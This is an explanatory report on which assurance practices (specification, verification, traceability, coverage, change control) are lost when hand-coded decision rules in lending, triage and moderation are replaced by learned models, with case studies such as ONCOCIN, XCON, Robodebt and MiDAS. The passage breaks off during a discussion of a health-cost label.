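# What assurance practices are lost when hand-coded rules give way to learned models

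## Rules, learned models and what assurance means

Banks, hospitals and online platforms make the same few kinds of decision many thousands of times, such as whether to lend, whether to stop a card payment, which patient sees a doctor first and which posts to take down. For decades they made many of these decisions with rules that people wrote out condition by condition and programmers turned into code. Software of this kind is a *rule system*. A *learned model* does the same job, but an algorithm determines its behaviour by fitting it to data, usually records of past cases. Learned models have been replacing rules since the early 1990s, much faster in some fields than in others.

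The change from hand-coded rules to learned models matters to anyone who has to vouch for the software. *Assurance* means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what it should. Most of the customary ways of gaining it were developed for programs that a person could read.

### One application, decided twice

Suppose a lender's credit committee sets a policy of refusing anyone who has a credit score below 620, spends more than 43% of monthly income on debt payments, or has missed a payment in the past year, and approving everyone else. (Common US credit scores run from 300 to 850, and higher means safer.) A program checks these rules in order. An applicant with no missed payments and debt payments at 20% of income has a score of 612, mainly because their credit history is short. The program stops at the first rule and refuses the application. Anyone with access to the code can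 find the line that caused the refusal and the policy rule it implements.

Now the lender switches to a learned model. It gathers its records of past loans, including which borrowers defaulted, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers in a formula until its predictions fit those outcomes. The formula gives the same applicant a 3.9% chance of default, and the lender approves the loan because it accepts anything under 5%. The number 620 appears nowhere in the new software. The credit score still counts, but only in combination with the rest of the file, and no written policy rule corresponds to the result.

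The US mortgage market saw a similar change in November 2025. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, runs a system called Desktop Underwriter that assesses whether a loan qualifies. A single borrower used to need a credit score of at least 620, and people borrowing together needed an average of at least 620. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced the end of both minimums for loan files created from 16 November. The system now relies on its own risk assessment, which combines factors from the credit report and the loan application. Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors, so borrowers can still look up what counts, but there is no longer a single score that rules a loan out.

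### The vocabulary of checking

Engineers split the question of which decision was right, the refusal or the approval, into parts, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has defined unusually carefully. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is written for makers of medical devices, but the agency considers its principles applicable to any software. Later FDA guidance replaces only the section on production equipment and quality-system software, so the definitions still apply.

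A *specification* states what a system must do, separately from the system, so that someone can judge the system against it. The FDA defines it as "a document that states requirements". The lender's four-line policy is a specification, and the code follows it almost word for word. The learned model has no such specification. The lender's goal is to approve people who will repay, but nobody wrote down what should happen to a person with a short history and a score of 612. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty to how the rules are produced. Programmers write rules deductively, whereas a learning algorithm produces them inductively from examples, so a specification that once covered only the code must now also cover the data and the learning process.

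*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. For the rule system, a tester can read the first condition and then try scores of 619, 620 and 621. The FDA also expects verification to check for completeness (some rule covers every case) and consistency (no two rules conflict), and for small rule sets a computer can sometimes prove both. For the learned model, a tester can verify that the program computes its formula correctly and applies the 5% cut-off, but can't tell from reading the formula whether 3.9% is the right figure for this applicant.

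*Validation* checks whether the system serves its real purpose in its real setting. Rules compare less well here. The 620 cutoff could pass every verification test and still be a bad policy if most people with scores of 612 repay their loans. A learned model at least starts from evidence about repayment, but that evidence covers only approved borrowers, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

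*Traceability* is the ability to link each requirement to the part of the system that carries it out, and each part to its requirement. With hand-coded rules, an auditor can follow a requirement about missed payments to one condition in the code and its test, or start from an unexplained condition and look for the requirement that authorised it. In a large learned model, a missed payment may affect the output through thousands of parameters, none of which belongs to that requirement alone.

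*Change control* is the procedure by which people propose, assess, test, approve and record a change and, if necessary, reverse it. Raising a loan rule's cutoff from 620 to 640 means editing one line, whereas refitting a model on this year's loans can shift every number in it. Hand-coded rules were never safe to edit casually, though. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 to software failures. In 192 of those, or 79%, a change made after the product's first release had introduced the defect. The agency advised analysing the effect of even a small change on the entire system, then retesting the parts that were not meant to change.

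### From if-then rules to language models

Designs range from the four-line policy to the most opaque model, and much of the argument about "AI" in these fields depends on where a system sits in that range.

If-then rules need no data because people who know the business write the conditions and outcomes. A *scorecard* awards points for each answer on the application and compares the total with a pass mark. It is still a rule system if experts chose the points from experience, but it is a learned model if an algorithm derived them from past loans, even though it fits on a sheet of paper.

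*Logistic regression*, the traditional workhorse of credit scoring, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Here p is the chance of default, the x's are facts about the applicant, and the b's are the numbers that fitting finds. If the applicant's z is −3.2, p is 3.9%, as above. If a missed payment has a weight of 0.9, a reviewer can work out by hand that one such payment raises z to −2.3 and p to 9.1%, so the lender refuses the application.

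That simplicity limits the model. In its plain form, a missed payment adds the same 0.9 for everyone. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drew up from discussions with large banks, gives the example of a late payment on a card the customer hardly uses, which may signal much less risk than one on a card in constant use. Developers can work around the limit by building separate scorecards for different groups of applicants, but this takes manual effort, and most such models have fewer than a dozen groups.

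*Boosted decision trees* automate the search for groups. A decision tree sorts applicants through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm chooses both the questions and the thresholds. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, fitting each to the remaining errors, and sums their outputs. No person wrote any of the trees, and although a single tree looks much like a set of if-then rules, the sum of several hundred does not.

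A *neural network* passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts all the weights together. The intermediate values, which FinRegLab calls "latent features", are combinations of inputs that may have no everyday name.

*Large language models* are very big neural networks that developers train to predict the next word across enormous quantities of text. An organisation can give such a model its written policy as an instruction, together with the case to decide. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for content moderation. Staff can again read the policy in plain language and edit it without retraining the model, so systems can't be ordered neatly from readable to unreadable. But the text does not determine decisions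 as code would. Palla and colleagues note that switching from paragraphs to bullet points can alter a model's outputs, and that checking whether the model applies the policy as intended often means comparing its decisions with those of people. According to FinRegLab, banks have mostly kept such models out of lending decisions because of doubts about whether they could manage the risks.

### The replacement in four fields

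Card fraud detection was the first to move from hand-coded rules to learned models. Falcon, a neural network that scores payments as they happen, came onto the market in 1992, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*. American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers were using it by the time HNC Software, its owner then, was preparing customers for the year 2000. The system included a component that attached reasons to each score to show analysts where to look, so the demand for explanations is about as old as the commercial use of these models.

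Learned models were adopted more slowly in credit than in fraud detection. Automated scoring took several decades to spread, mostly as logistic regression, and banks hesitated to use anything more complex. FinRegLab attributes this to regulatory and technical considerations. US law, for example, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons, which is easier with four written rules than with four hundred decision trees. The gap may since have narrowed. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed financial firms worldwide for the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* and found that 58% of respondents were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. Those figures include pilots, and "AI" covers many different things, so they are weak evidence of how many loans complex models decide.

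In emergency medicine, the rules have mainly been procedures for staff to follow rather than software. About 20 senior doctors and nurses in Manchester devised a common triage scheme in the 1990s because they found existing practice chaotic. It was published in 1996, and at least 90% of UK emergency departments later adopted it, according to the review *Manchester Triage System*. In the procedure described in the cohort study *Triage and hospitalization outcomes in the geriatric population of an emergency department*, a nurse picks the flowchart for the patient's complaint and works down a list of signs. The first sign that is present determines which of five levels of urgency the patient is given. At the hospital in Merano, Italy, that supplied the data for *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System*, the levels correspond to maximum waits from zero to 240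 minutes.

Scores and trained models now compete with flowcharts of this kind. The literature review in *Predicting triage of pediatric patients in the emergency department using machine learning* cites evidence that learned models predict hospital admission and critical illness better than reference triage methods. It also cites a comparison on 500 patients in which the most accurate AI model rated 42.6% of the most urgent cases too low, while nurses rated 3.4% too low. Predicting who will be admitted is evidently a different task from deciding who can safely wait, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

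Chatbots now also perform triage outside the hospital. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) presents the first independent safety evaluation of the system, published that February. The researchers tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions, which produced 960 responses. According to the abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system underestimated the urgency of 52% of the true emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis. This is a poor result on the cases that triage exists to catch, although the test didn't involve real patients and covered a consumer product as it stood in early 2026.

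Content moderation has passed through the most stages. Early tools searched for banned keywords or compared a file's digital fingerprint, its *hash*, with those of known prohibited files. Palla and colleagues point out that small alterations defeated both. Platforms then trained classifiers on posts that human annotators had labelled according to written guidelines. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, introduced AI moderation in 2017 to filter violent extremist material, according to a Guardian article quoted in WorldbyStorm's *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026). In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company's newer tools run on large language models. By June, Meta aimed to move more than 90% of review work for some formats to AI within the year, according to The News International's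 *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Much of what Meta is replacing is human review, and the written standards stay the same. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta says its latest tests show the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true, because Meta's figures are averages, which can improve while posts in some languages fare worse.

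### Why organisations switch, and what they keep

Organisations most often give accuracy as their reason for replacing rules with learned models. Rigid lending rules miss circumstances that would show whether an applicant is a good or bad risk, and FinRegLab expects better predictions to increase approvals and reduce defaults. Another reason is coverage. Roughly a quarter of US adults have little or no traditional credit history, so a policy built around a credit score has little data on them. Meta (2026) says that its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage was limited to around 80 languages.

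Easier upkeep is another reason to switch. A moderation team that revises its guidelines can seldom afford to relabel all its old training data, but with a language model it only has to supply the new text. Lenders with simple models tend to add rules for what the model leaves out, and a model that covers more may need fewer of them. Meta also expects to rely less on outside contractors, so cost is presumably a factor too.

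Few organisations replace all their rules with learned models. In FinRegLab's example, a lender might automatically approve every score of 700 or more, refuse everything below 600 and send the rest for further analysis. In content moderation, Palla and colleagues describe people working alongside language models and overseeing them. Hand-written rules that limit or override a model's output, known as *overlays*, are common in credit. FinRegLab therefore cautions against judging a scoring model in isolation. The applicant with a score of 612 does not benefit from the model's 3.9% estimate if the old 620 rule is still applied first.

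## Recording what the rule system guarantees

Before a lender retires its loan rules, someone should write down what those rules guarantee. Without that list, nobody can tell afterwards which guarantees were lost. The usual candidates for the list are that every case gets an answer, no two rules conflict, each rule has a source in written policy, the same application always gets the same result, the tests have run every branch of the code, and staff can predict the effect of an edit before making it.

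Each entry needs evidence beside it, because a rule system can have or lack these properties without anyone knowing. A catch-all rule, for example, makes a rule set formally complete but hides the cases nobody thought about. The four-line loan policy refuses applicants on three grounds and approves everyone else. If an applicant has no credit score, the program may not apply the rule against scores below 620, depending on how it treats a blank field. The last line could then approve the applicant automatically, which the credit committee presumably never intended.

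### Eight combinations for one drug

The classic demonstration of a systematic check used ONCOCIN, a rule system that advised doctors at Stanford on cancer patients in experimental treatment programmes. Each programme had a protocol that set the drugs, the doses and the reasons for changing them, so that researchers could compare patients fairly. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that looked for faults in ONCOCIN's rules without needing patients or even a working version of ONCOCIN.

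The checker gathers all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. It then builds a table with a row for each possible combination of the conditions those rules use, and notes which rules apply in each row. If two rules apply and give different results, they conflict. If they give the same result, one of them is redundant. If no rule applies, the checker reports that a rule may be missing.

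The published example concerns Cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug given as part of a combination called CVP. A developer had just added one rule and deleted another, and wanted to know whether the edit had broken anything. Seven rules set the dose according to whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for an unreduced dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of body surface (mg/m²).

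| | Counts good? | First cycle? | First since radiation? | Rules that apply and the dose they give | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80: 250 mg/m² (76 as default) | No problem |
| C2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667 and 67: both give 250 mg/m², reduced for low counts | Redundant |
| C3 | Yes | Yes | No | 76 as default: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | No problem |
| C4 | No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
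| C5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82: previous dose, up to 250 mg/m² (76 as default) | No problem |
| C6 | No | No | Yes | 600: previous dose, up to 250 mg/m²; 69: the same, reduced for low counts | Conflict |
| C7 | Yes | No | No | 76 as default: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | No problem |
| C8 | No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

In the first row, rules 80 and 76 both apply and give different doses. They don't conflict, because rule 76 is a default, which ONCOCIN tries only when every ordinary rule has failed. The checker has to account for that ordering, or it would wrongly report a conflict.

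Rules 600 and 69 are both ordinary rules, so C6 is a real conflict. If a patient's previous dose was 200 mg/m² and low blood counts call for three-quarters of it, rule 600 gives 200 and rule 69 gives 150. ONCOCIN stops at the first rule that succeeds, so the dose would depend on which rule it tried first. Rule 600 is probably the mistake, because it uses the same formula as rule 82, which is meant for patients with good counts. The checker can't identify which rule is wrong because it contains no medical knowledge.

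Both gaps, C4 and C8, concern patients with low counts who are not in their first cycle after radiation. Rule 76 doesn't cover them because it requires good counts. For C4, the checker prints a draft rule in English with all three conditions filled in and a blank for the dose, which only an oncologist can supply.

An expert also has to judge what the checker flags. Suwa and colleagues regard conflict as the only fault it looks for that is certain to be an error. Redundant rules do immediate harm in a system that adds up evidence, such as a scorecard, because they count the same fact twice. In a system that stops at the first match, they do no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. Some of the rules the checker reports as missing would apply only to patients who can't exist, such as pregnant men.

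*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a chapter by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe that is a later version of the article, describes how the team used the checker while building ONCOCIN. The checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules filed under the wrong context. Once, the checker proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of conditions, and in discussing it the team realised that several yes-or-no conditions were really alternative values of a single variable. The chapter gives no counts, so it shows which kinds of error a systematic check can find in a carefully built rule set but not how common they were.

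### When the table gets too big

A table of every combination works well for three conditions, but p conditions that can each take m values need m^p rows, so ten yes-or-no conditions need 1,024 rows and thirty need more than a billion. ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because its designers had already divided the rules into small contexts. Many rule systems have no such division. Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, mention two of their own systems, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90% of the rules set the same quantity and would all go in one table.

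Checking existing rules for conflicts takes much less computation than looking for missing rules. Comparing every pair of n rules takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 21 for the seven Cytoxan rules and 124,750 for a set of 500. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes CHECK, a program that engineers at Lockheed built on pairwise comparison. CHECK reports redundant and conflicting rules, as ONCOCIN's checker did, along with several faults that the earlier program ignored: conditions that nothing can satisfy, conclusions that nothing uses, and rules that form a loop. It also charts which rules depend on which.

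CHECK finds circular rules by comparing each rule's conclusion with the conditions of all the others. Preece and colleagues give the example of a university where, under one rule, an enrolled member of the university is a student and, under another, a student is enrolled. A program that follows both rules could loop forever.

CHECK, however, tested completeness less thoroughly than its predecessor. It looked only for values that no rule mentions, such as medium orders when the rules mention only small and large ones. A rule set can mention every value of every condition and still have no rule for some combination of them. For example, it might mention medium orders in one rule and urgent orders in another, with no rule that applies to medium orders that are urgent.

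Neither checker looked for conflicts or redundant rules along chains of reasoning, in which one rule's conclusion becomes another's condition. CHECK traced such chains only to find circular ones. Later tools did look for these faults, but could need a lot of computation. KB-Reducer, which AT&T developed, worked out every minimal set of inputs that leads to each conclusion. According to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, it needed ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules. In the worst case the number of input sets is 3^n for n inputs, because each input may be true, false or irrelevant. For 25 inputs, that is about 847 billion. Boeing ran a later version on seven of its own systems, none of which came near the worst case, and found a variety of faults.

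COVER, the tool built by Preece's group, takes a shortcut by considering only combinations of facts that existing rules already connect. It found faults in systems belonging to Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and Britain's health services, and its simplest checks caught the most. But it may miss a gap that involves two facts no rule connects. This is a weakness because a combination the experts never considered is the sort of gap a completeness check should reveal.

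"Complete" can therefore mean several things in an inventory, so the entry should record whether someone tried every combination, only the combinations that seemed relevant, or only single values. It should also record who decided which combinations were impossible.

### Where each rule came from

Traceability is often the weakest entry, because many rule systems never had a specification. In *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a report for NASA, Morell (1989) records the usual excuse that writing the specification would be more work than writing the rules. An auditor who wants to know what a rule is for then has only the rule itself to consult. As a modest remedy, Morell suggested noting the source of each rule in a medical system, so that a program could at least confirm that every source is on a list of reliable ones.

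For a lender, the equivalent note would give the credit policy clause and its version date. The date matters most where the policy is itself law. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) point out that legislatures amend and repeal laws at irregular, unpredictable intervals, and they blame the resulting upkeep for the limited practical use of legal knowledge based systems.

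Someone should investigate rules with no traceable source before they are deleted. A rule against lending above a certain amount to one type of business might be left over from a product that no longer exists, or it might just as easily be the bank's response to a fraud ten years ago or a promise to a regulator. The new model won't reproduce the rule unless someone finds out why it exists.

Repeatable output is easier to establish, and learned models often provide it too. A finished model with fixed weights normally gives the same application the same score every time, as the rules did. Rule systems weren't always as predictable as their reputation suggests. When several rules matched at once, many systems chose between them by a built-in strategy that a rule's author might never have considered. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*,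 proposed replacing such hidden strategies with explicit ones for this reason. With learned models, the variation enters during training. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, note that training a neural network twice on the same data may produce two different networks.

### What the tests have exercised

Even a small program can have too many possible inputs to test them all. If credit scores run from 300 to 850, debt payments are a whole percentage of income from 0 to 100, and a missed payment is recorded as yes or no, the loan policy has 111,302 possible inputs, and a computer could test every one. Adding income in whole dollars up to $200,000 raises the number to about 22 billion.

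Testers therefore use the structure of the code to decide when they have tested enough. *Branch coverage* is the share of the program's branches that at least one test has taken. If the programmer wrote the loan policy as three separate checks, four test applicants are enough for 100% branch coverage. Three of them each fail at a different check, and the fourth passes all three.

That figure depends on how the programmer laid out the code. The same policy could be written as a single statement that refuses anyone who fails the first, second or third check. Two applicants, one refused and one approved, would then give full branch coverage, though the tests might never include a refusal for excessive debt. A stricter measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, prevents this by requiring tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. That again takes four applicants, one who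 passes every check and three who each fail a different check. Testing every combination of the three conditions would take eight.

The FDA's validation guidance treats branch coverage as a minimum for most software, and aviation authorities expect the stricter measure for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Code can satisfy either measure and still be wrong. If someone typed the debt limit as 34% instead of 43%, test applicants at 20% and 50% would still get the correct results, and only a test between 34% and 43% would expose the error.

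Branch coverage is almost meaningless for a learned model. The lender's formula contains one decision, whether the estimated chance of default is under 5%, so one approval and one refusal cover every branch but barely test whether the weights are sensible. A team that has always reported 100% coverage could truthfully keep reporting it after the switch, even though the check would be much weaker.

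In 2017, Salay and colleagues reviewed the first edition (2011) of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, to see which of its software techniques make sense for a learned component. The standard's part on software lists 75 techniques, 34 for single units of code and the rest for the architecture that joins the units together. About 40% of the 34, or 13 or 14 techniques, had no meaning for a learned component.

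Boundary tests carried over unchanged because they involve only inputs and outputs. Fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to see what happens, also carried over unchanged, since they can cut a neural network's connections or scramble its weights. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes had no counterpart.

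The 40% figure is a crude measure of lost safety, since a neural network is no less safe for lacking a rule about variable names. But the naming rule existed to help reviewers understand the code and spot mistakes, and that need remains. Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the aim of each technique, so that engineers could meet it by other means. They also found a more basic mismatch, because the standard assumes that developers can fully specify what a component does, and a set of training examples is not a specification.

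Their count is now out of date. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, addresses harm that occurs even though nothing has broken, for example when a working camera system fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and covers AI in road vehicles, including requirements for data and the evidence that a safety argument needs. Car makers therefore no longer have to adapt a checklist meant for hand-written code to a neural network.

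### Edits that did not stay local

Being able to change one rule at a time is perhaps the most attractive guarantee on the list. If the lender raises its minimum score from 620 to 640, the change affects exactly those applicants who score 620 to 639 and pass the other two checks. Staff can work this out for every possible applicant before the change goes live. They can't do the same when they refit a model, so models need their own release procedure.

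Some experimental evidence supports the claim that rules are easy to change. Morell cites a study by Ricks and Abbott, who built the same flight-information program twice, once with rules and once conventionally. The rule-based version was easier to modify, and the modifications introduced fewer errors.

Digital Equipment Corporation had more trouble with XCON, one of the first big commercial successes of rule-based AI. Customers ordered Digital's computers as long lists of parts, and XCON checked that the parts would work together, added any missing ones and planned where everything went in the cabinets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules.

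In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account, Polit describes the handover. Digital's engineers didn't know the programming language and needed about a year, and much help from the university, to take over maintenance, which Polit thought was probably the largest cost of such a system. Digital eventually set up fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship for the people who maintained its rules.

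XCON had 2,500 rules when Polit wrote about it and 6,200 by 1987. About half of them changed every year as new products came out, or roughly a dozen every working day. XCON still configured computers satisfactorily, but Yen and colleagues call its maintenance a "nightmare" and attribute much of the trouble to rules whose purpose nobody had stated clearly. An engineer could read what a rule did and still not know what it was for or what else relied on it.

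The automatic checkers would have been little help. XCON was written in one of a family of languages whose rules change a shared memory, and each change determines which rules can act next. The effect of an edit therefore depends on everything that has happened so far in the run. Preece judges the usual methods of detecting conflicts and gaps to be not very effective for such systems.

XCON shows that rules are easy to edit only when the rule set is small or its designers have divided it into parts with clear purposes. An existing system's change log is better evidence of how easy its rules are to edit than its architecture is. If one edit in five needed a second edit to repair the damage, the inventory should give that figure, because the new model has to be compared with the rules as staff maintained them in practice.

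### Correct code, wrong policy

A rule system can satisfy every technical entry in the inventory and still do great harm. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a scheme later known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. It compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income people had declared while claiming benefits. When the figures differed and the person didn't produce payslips or similar evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

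For example, a person might claim benefits while out of work for half the year, then find a job paying A$2,000 a fortnight. They earn A$26,000 over the year and declare everything correctly. Averaging assigns them A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system therefore calculates A$13,000 of undeclared income and issues a demand to repay benefits the person was entitled to.

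That program covers every case, contains no conflicting rules and gives the same answer each time. It also passes verification against the instruction that officials gave. But the instruction itself was wrong, because Australian law made benefits depend on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

A royal commission found in 2023 that the government's own lawyers had raised the problem in 2014. Terry Carney, who heard welfare appeals on a tribunal, ruled in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal the ruling or stop the practice. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato had brought. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people.

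Because the rule was readable, lawyers could describe the method in a sentence and show that it was unlawful in general, without arguing about each debt separately. That is an advantage over a model whose errors differ from person to person for reasons nobody can state. But the remedy came only after a court case, and by then the scheme had run for more than four years.

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the weeks. A person who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits could appear to have drawn wages and benefits at the same time. MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. The agency's second mistake was to let the system record a finding of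 fraud if no answer arrived in time, with a penalty of four times the money in question.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made with no human involvement, and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%. It also reversed 44% of the findings in which staff had played some part. Spreading the wages produced false evidence of overpayment, as in Australia. Treating silence as guilt was a separate error. The law sensibly required intent for fraud, but the agency replaced that test with one a computer could check, whether the person had missed a deadline, which is very little evidence of intent.

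These failures call for different repairs. The conflict between ONCOCIN's rules 600 and 69 is an error in the rules, since at most one of them can match the protocol, and a programmer can fix it once a doctor has said which. A programmer could not have repaired Robodebt without disobeying the policy. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, a reviewer has to compare the code with the written instruction, and then the instruction with the law or purpose behind it. Traceability that stops at an internal memo covers only the first comparison. A reviewer of Robodebt could have traced every line of code to an official decision, but would have found no section of the Social Security Act that allowed averaging.

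This distinction matters when a team trains a model on the old system's records, because the outcomes in those records are the old rules' decisions and the data do not show which were mistakes. A fraud model trained on MiDAS's fully automated findings would have learned from data in which 93% of the people labelled as fraudsters were innocent. The inventory should list the decisions that reviewers, tribunals or courts have overturned, and the rule that produced each one, so that the team can correct or remove those records before training.

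## Stating what the learned model must do

Once a lender knows what its old rules guaranteed, it has to state what the new model must do rather than leave the training data to define this, even though it already has thousands of past loans with known outcomes. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of ways to show that a learned model is safe to use, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) describe teams setting the requirements first and then gathering data to suit them. They nevertheless come close to letting the data define the requirements when they write that the data "encode the requirements we wish to be embodied in our ML model".

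The fullest case against relying on examples comes from work on cars. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, point out that a specification covers every case, even if there are infinitely many, while a training set lists a finite number. A lender's records of 200,000 loans cover at most one in 111,000 of the loan policy's roughly 22 billion possible inputs. The model produces an answer for all the others, and the records don't show whether those answers are right.

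Training doesn't check whether the examples are right either. It fits the model to them, so the model will largely agree with them even where they are wrong. If a clerk recorded a good borrower as a defaulter, a model that reproduces the mistake scores better in training. Testing on loans held back from training is more informative, because it shows whether the fit extends to new cases of the same kind. But the held-back loans come from the same files and contain the same sorts of mistakes.

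Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much ordinary checking depends on having a specification. They weighted the methods in the car safety standard ISO 26262 by how strongly it recommends each one. If engineers can read the software but have no specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If they have a specification but can't read the software, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods apply. The count is crude, but it suggests that a team with an unreadable model can still use most of the testing methods if it writes down what the model should do.

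### Tasks that never had a complete specification

A good reply to this argument is that for some tasks the old rules had no complete specification either. Salay and colleagues called functions such as recognising a pedestrian "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture such human categories and people also need examples.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a similar case. One long-used screening rule gives a warning when at least two of four signs (temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white blood cell count) are abnormal. Running can raise a person's pulse and breathing rate enough to meet it. A tester could verify that a program applied this rule perfectly, but nobody had an equally exact specification of sepsis. A hospital that replaces the rule with a learned model therefore loses less than it might seem, because the specification it gives up covered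 only the signs.

The same applies to harassment and most other things that platforms prohibit. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,000 in Meta's. Even long policies take judgement to apply. When two of the researchers separately labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, their agreement was high but incomplete (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and a third had to settle the differences.

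Teams should still specify what they can. Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers program any requirement they can specify completely and use learning only for the rest. Sometimes a stricter requirement is easier to specify. Nobody can fully define "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but engineers can build "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" from sensors and ordinary code, and it covers pedestrians too. This substitution works if the car only has to avoid hitting things, but not if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a bin.

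### Sorting the clauses of a loan policy

Credit is a mixed case. Suppose the lender expands its short policy into seven clauses before it commissions a model.

| Clause | Can the lender state it exactly? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants must be at least 18 | Yes | Ordinary code that runs before the model |
| No loan may exceed $50,000 | Yes | Ordinary code |
| Debt payments must not exceed 43% of income | Yes, if the lender still wants it | Ordinary code, or nowhere |
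| An extra missed payment must never help an applicant | Yes, as a comparison between applications | A property the model must always have |
| An applicant's sex must not change the result | Yes, as a comparison between applications | A property, plus a check for indirect effects |
| Approve people who are likely to repay | No | The label and the data |
| Creditworthy people in every group should have a similar chance of approval | Only after choosing a measure and a limit | An error limit by group |

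The debt clause needs the most thought. If a regulator or an investor requires the 43% limit, the lender should keep it as code. If a committee chose 43% as a rough guide to who would default, the limit is a prediction, and the model can probably make a better one from the same facts.

The sixth clause is the reason for using a model. To make the clause usable, the lender needs a statement of purpose and a definition of the label. The purpose might be to make loans that people can repay without hardship, while keeping losses low enough to stay in business. No test can check this purpose directly, but reviewers can judge the label against it.

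The *label* is the outcome that the model is trained to predict. Here it is "default", which the lender has to define, for instance as falling 90 days behind within two years, and the algorithm will fit whichever definition it receives. Under the 90-day definition, a borrower who pays every instalment 60 days late counts as a success, as does one who first stops paying in the third year. So does someone who keeps up only by borrowing elsewhere at ruinous rates, although hardship is mentioned in the model's purpose.

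### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

A label can undermine a system's purpose without anyone noticing. In the 2010s, US health systems used commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one at a large academic hospital, using records from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients.

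The model was meant to find people with complex health needs, and its training label was the total cost of a patient's care in the following year. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat and the programme was partly meant to save money. It was also normal practice: the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used tools by how accurately they predicted cost.

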